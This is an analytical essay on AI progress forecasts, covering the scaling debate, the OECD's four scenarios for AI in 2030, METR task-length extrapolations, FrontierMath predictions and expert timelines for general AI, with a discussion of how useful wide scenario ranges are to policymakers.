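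Mitchell's own puzzles show how hard it is to settle the dispute with test scores. In October 2025 she and colleagues reported that o3 matched or exceeded human accuracy on them when it received the grids as text. But when they asked the model to state the rules it had used, those rules often relied on superficial features of the grids and captured the intended concept less often than people's rules did. A supporter of scaling can say that it took only two years for a model to pass a test GPT-4 mostly failed in 2023, while Mitchell can say that the model passed without learning the concepts being tested. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on whether the model's shortcuts fail on new problems.

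Some prominent researchers have changed their views. Chollet, who had called language models a distraction from general intelligence, accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks. Sutskever moved in the other direction, saying in November 2025 that the age of scaling, which he dated from 2020 to 2025, was giving way to an age of research, and that models still generalise far worse than people. Richard Sutton, whose essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is popular with supporters of scaling, argued in 2025 that language models were a dead end because they learn from what people write instead of from their own experience.

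LeCun has not changed his view. He left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, and in September 2026 he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. Marcus has changed his emphasis more than his conclusion. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", a claim that became hard to defend in the following years. His more recent criticism of METR's time horizons is mainly about reliability.

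The view that a slowdown was "by far most likely" is *not borne out* as of October 2026. The opposing view was that extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. "Extremely rapid" has no definition to check against, but the view is *borne out* for mathematics, where AI went from olympiad problems to open research questions within a year. The claim that scaling with moderate innovations can reach human level is *unresolved*.

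The sceptics' claims about four missing abilities have held up to different degrees. The claim about abstraction from a few examples is *overtaken* for grid puzzles, subject to Mitchell's reservation about how the models solve them. The claim about common sense is hard to assess because the examples keep changing once models get them right. The claims about causal reasoning and world models are *unresolved*, and the best test of them is probably physical work, where a machine has to predict the effects of its own actions. A robot that learned an unfamiliar chore from 20 hours of practice would be strong evidence against LeCun, unless its makers had used the kind of world model he recommends, in which case both sides would probably cite it as support.

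## Forecasts and the four scenarios for 2030

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues replaced the old range of "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" with four scenarios for 2030, which the OECD developed with help from the report's writers. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), published the same day as the report, describes the scenarios in full.

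| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | How it gets there | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with detailed prompting and checking | Larger training runs and reasoning methods stop paying off, or investment falls, and no major new method appears | Passenger aircraft speed, which levelled off at about 500 knots |
| Progress slows | Clearly defined tasks that take hours or days, as a useful assistant. Robots work mostly in controlled places | Existing methods bring smaller gains, investors see lower returns, and energy or data run short | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
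| Progress continues | Many month-long professional tasks on a computer, as an expert collaborator that needs only general direction | Compute, data and methods keep growing at current rates | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Anything a remote worker can do, as well as people or better. Robots still mostly lag behind people | Breakthroughs add to continued scaling, and AI does more of the research | DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster and faster |

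One analogue for a stall in AI progress is the speed of airliners, which has changed little since the 1960s. Drag rises sharply near the speed of sound, but Concorde flew passengers at twice that speed for 27 years, so the limit was mostly what airlines could sell at a profit. AI progress could stall for the same reason, if better models were technically possible but cost more than customers would pay.

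The example of acceleration is the cost of reading a human genome, which fell from about $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 in 2020. If the cost had halved every two years, it would have fallen only to about $140,000. Most of the drop came in the few years after 2007, when new machines came into use, and then the decline slowed.

### How the OECD built the scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues combined published research, expert interviews, foresight methods such as trend analysis, and extrapolations of past progress, using evidence up to October 2025. They described AI in each scenario with the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which rate nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The abilities are language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition (monitoring one's own reasoning), knowledge and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence.

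The best AI of late 2024 was rated 2 or 3 on each of nine abilities. If progress stalls, the ratings stay the same through 2030. If it slows, language reaches 4, and social interaction, problem solving and metacognition rise from 2 to 3. If it continues, six of the nine abilities reach 4. If it accelerates, the two physical abilities reach 4 and the rest reach 5. Hobbs and colleagues call the ratings hypothetical. They also describe the changes as being "from 2025", although the starting ratings predate most of the progress in reasoning models.

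The main scenarios assume that abilities keep improving at their current relative rates. Hobbs and colleagues also describe eight variants in which those rates change, such as "Forgetful AI", which reasons well but can't retain what it learns, and "Digital-Only AI", which makes hardly any progress with physical tasks. Bengio and colleagues left the variants out of the report.

The extrapolations start from METR's measurements of task length. The table shows the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI would complete with a 50% success rate in mid-2030.

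| Kind of task | Starting point | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |
| Using a computer | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over a month | Over a month |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | Over a month |
| Driving without human intervention | 93 minutes | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

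If progress stalls, the length doubles once more and then stops growing. If progress continues, the length keeps doubling at the current rate, which for software is every seven months. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and if it accelerates, each takes 10% less time. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary". If each doubling took 30% less time than the one before, the fourth scenario would arrive in 2027, and if each took 3% less, it would arrive in 2034.

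The days in the table are 24 hours long, because Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes. METR measures working time, so 24 days of software engineering means about 580 hours, or more than three months in a full-time job. The third scenario refers only to month-long tasks. The difference may arise because the scenario requires AI to do the tasks dependably, while the extrapolation requires success only half of the time.

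### Why all four count as plausible

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts: Bengio, six of the Safety Report's senior advisers, the Osaka University roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, and someone from the UK AI Security Institute, which does part of the report's secretariat work. A larger OECD group then reviewed the scenarios. Because of the overlap in experts, neither the OECD's paper nor the Safety Report can be used as independent confirmation of the other's view.

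The experts interviewed about what AI would be able to do in 2030 described levels that matched the second and third scenarios. All of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Some included superintelligence by 2030 in that range, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. Bengio and colleagues wrote only that there was "little expert consensus" on the likeliest trajectory. That is compatible with the interviews, but it would have been more informative to add that the experts' expectations matched the two middle scenarios.

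Neither publication gives probabilities for the scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues think the uncertainty is too great and call the evidence "insufficient to discount any" of the four. An outcome with a 2% chance and one with a 40% chance could both meet that standard. They do give reasons to consider a complete stall less likely, writing that some useful new algorithms are likely to appear by 2030 and that even disappointing returns from scaling should bring some improvement. The 2026 edition's closest thing to a probability for the fourth scenario is the small METR survey on AI speeding up AI research, in which both groups thought a threefold acceleration unlikely.

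### Which descriptions AI already meets

The first scenario, in which AI in 2030 closely resembles the best AI of 2025, was out of date almost at once. Its limit for software tasks was twice GPT-5's 137 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed that limit in December 2025, two months before the scenarios appeared. The scenario also has AI struggling with novel problems, which stopped being true of mathematics in 2026. A plateau could still begin in 2027, and Hobbs and colleagues allow for a late one, but AI would then level off well above the capabilities the scenario describes. The possibility that AI in 2030 will be about as capable as it was in 2025 is *overtaken*.

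AI already matches much of the second scenario, at least in work done on a computer. Hobbs and colleagues expected "researcher-level structured reasoning" in fields such as mathematics, and agents that could complete clearly defined tasks lasting hours to days. The mathematical results and METR's software tests both fit this. The scenario also expected reliability that was often competitive with people's, which AI has not clearly reached. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the company's real research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

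The length of software tasks that AI can complete has grown faster than in any of the scenarios. GPT-5's result on METR's enlarged task set was 3 hours 34 minutes. If that had grown along the OECD's curves, it would have reached about 11 hours by September 2026 in the second scenario, 13 in the third and 14 in the fourth. GPT-6 Astra reportedly manages about 40 hours. That figure is second-hand and comes from a newer set of tasks, but it would have to be about three times too high for the pace to match even the fourth scenario.

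The same calculation shows a weakness in the scenarios as a planning tool. After 13 months, the slowing and accelerating curves are only three hours apart, which is less than the uncertainty in a single measurement. In 2026, an official could not have used this measure to tell which of the three scenarios was coming true, even if AI had followed one of them exactly.

AI does not yet fully meet the third scenario's description. Agents have finished some projects that would take people weeks, but those projects had clear specifications and automatic tests. When an agent wrote papers on open research questions, researchers rejected them. There is little evidence that AI can learn a job while doing it. The fourth scenario is further away, since it requires AI that sets and revises its own long-term plans as well as a person does. The second, third and fourth scenarios are all *unresolved*.

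AI in late 2026 mixes features of several scenarios, and its mathematical ability is far ahead of its reliability. The variants that Bengio and colleagues left out allow for this unevenness, and "Digital-Only AI" roughly matches it.

### The FrontierMath forecast

Bengio and colleagues also cite a forecast from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP has repeatedly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since the summer of 2025. The experts gave a 50% chance that AI would correctly answer 55% of "undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems" by 2027 and 75% of them by 2030.

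FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, and a program can check the answers. According to the technical supplement to the same chapter, about a quarter of the problems are at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, half need graduate-level knowledge, and the hardest quarter are research questions that would take leading mathematicians hours or days. These three groups are Tiers 1 to 3, and Epoch AI added a harder fourth tier of 50 research-level problems in July 2025.

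"Undergraduate-level" is therefore wrong for most of the benchmark. Hobbs and colleagues more accurately describe it as a mixture of undergraduate and graduate problems, and the report's label is probably a shortened version of that description. The mistake makes the experts look much more pessimistic than they were. Models were already scoring over 90% on general undergraduate exams, so a reader might wonder why the experts expected them to miss almost half of such problems in 2027.

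The best models scored under 2% when the benchmark came out in 2024, and GPT-5 reached about 25% in 2025. That December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 40.3% on Tiers 1 to 3. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when the tier opened. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and it later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

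The two Tier 4 scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) introduced a corrected set of 43 problems on 12 June, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The panel had therefore unknowingly forecast scores on a faulty test. If every error had made the official answer wrong, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the old version, and the forecast of 75% could not have come true, though some errors were probably less serious, such as unclear wording. The correction can't explain most of the rise on Tier 4, because the earlier score of 5% was far below any limit the errors could have placed on scores.

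Both forecasts are *overtaken*, the first by more than a year and the second by about four years. This is an inference, because the forecasts appear to concern Tiers 1 to 3, but a model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems should easily score above 75% on the easier ones. OpenAI had access to most of the original problems, which would be a reason for doubt if Astra had not also solved open problems whose answers nobody knew.

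Bengio and colleagues also projected that trends could bring AI to research level across specialised scientific fields "in the next few years". Events have overtaken this projection for mathematics, but it is unresolved for the other sciences. The panel's median forecast that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030 is also unresolved. That share of current US consumption is about 35 GW, close to the 30 GW that Epoch AI expected to be available for AI by then.

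### When general AI might arrive

Other forecasters give dates for AI that can match people across many kinds of work, though they define it differently.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | Artificial general intelligence, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
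| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions. Its "weakly general" system has to hold a convincing conversation, do well on exams and learn an old video game. The "first general" system also has to assemble a complicated model car, so part of the four-year gap between the dates comes from the robotics requirement.

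*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) sets a higher bar. AI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel must agree that it has. The median estimate was an 80% chance of this before 2100. The experts placed half of that probability before 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by that year.

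AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects faster progress. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that task length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, while the OECD's third scenario assumes seven. If the length of task Astra can handle, now a working week, kept doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, by mid-2027 AI would succeed half of the time at software tasks that take a person a working month. That is about two years earlier than in the third scenario. This would apply only to tidy tasks like those METR uses.

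Some of the disagreement about dates is about what test scores mean. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores. But Eli Lifland of AI Futures, whose median date was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize who argues that human-level AI is several decades away, disagree about how well benchmarks measure AI's progress towards doing people's jobs. Erdil considers them a poorer guide than Lifland does, so he could accept Astra's FrontierMath score without changing his date much.

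The experts' record of predicting the scores themselves is poor. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict progress on several subjects, and 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that subject experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. But both groups underestimated AI on three benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. The experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, respectively, to the results AI achieved, and the superforecasters had assigned lower ones.

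None of those probabilities is strong evidence of bias on its own, because things with a 21% chance happen quite often. If the three results were independent, the chance of all three would have been about 2%. They weren't independent, because one surprise in AI progress can raise several scores at once, but three misses in the same direction still suggest a bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* warns that the median expert is probably still substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts also varied widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, well above the median forecast.

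This record is a good reason to move the panel's forecasts of test scores earlier. It is a weaker reason to move the panel's 2050 date for AI doing every office job better than most professionals, because the panel might be too pessimistic about tests and still be right about that date. The forecast dates are two decades apart, which supports the claim that experts do not agree on AI's trajectory.

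### Does such a wide range help policymakers?

The best argument for a wide range is that governments have to prepare for outcomes they can't predict. Bank regulators similarly test whether a bank would have enough capital after a severe recession, without needing to know how likely the recession is. An official can ask whether a country's exam system or cyber defences would cope with each scenario, and start with the measures that help in all four. A wide range also discourages planning only for the expected case, which past underestimates show is risky.

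The UK government plans in a similar way. *AI Scenarios 2030*, by the Government Office for Science, groups five scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. It combines these with other uncertainties, such as how widely people use AI, how many jobs it displaces and whether countries cooperate. Governments can influence all of those, so officials can use the scenarios to compare policies as well as outcomes. The OECD's scenarios, by contrast, cover little beyond what AI can do.

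Critics can reply that a range from no progress to superhuman AI excludes almost nothing. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and would prevent £200 million of damage, but only if progress accelerates. It is worth buying if the chance of acceleration is above 5%. Calling acceleration "plausible" does not tell officials whether the chance is that high, and they face similar choices in every budget. The comparison with banks also breaks down, because a bank passes or fails its test, while Bengio and colleagues did not say what a government should be able to withstand in each scenario.

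Adding probabilities to the scenarios would be difficult, as LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 shows. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the question asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Someone can expect 30% of the panel to choose rapid progress without believing that rapid progress has a 30% chance of happening. The Institute had already agreed to correct an earlier error in how it described the same results.

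The critics are right about budgets. Exact probabilities are difficult to get, but that does not excuse leaving out the rough information that was available. Bengio and colleagues could have reported that the nine experts mostly expected the second or third scenario. They could also have listed signs to watch for, such as agents reliably finishing week-long jobs in ordinary companies, and said which scenario each would make more likely. Officials could then have changed their plans between editions without anyone having to agree on a probability first.
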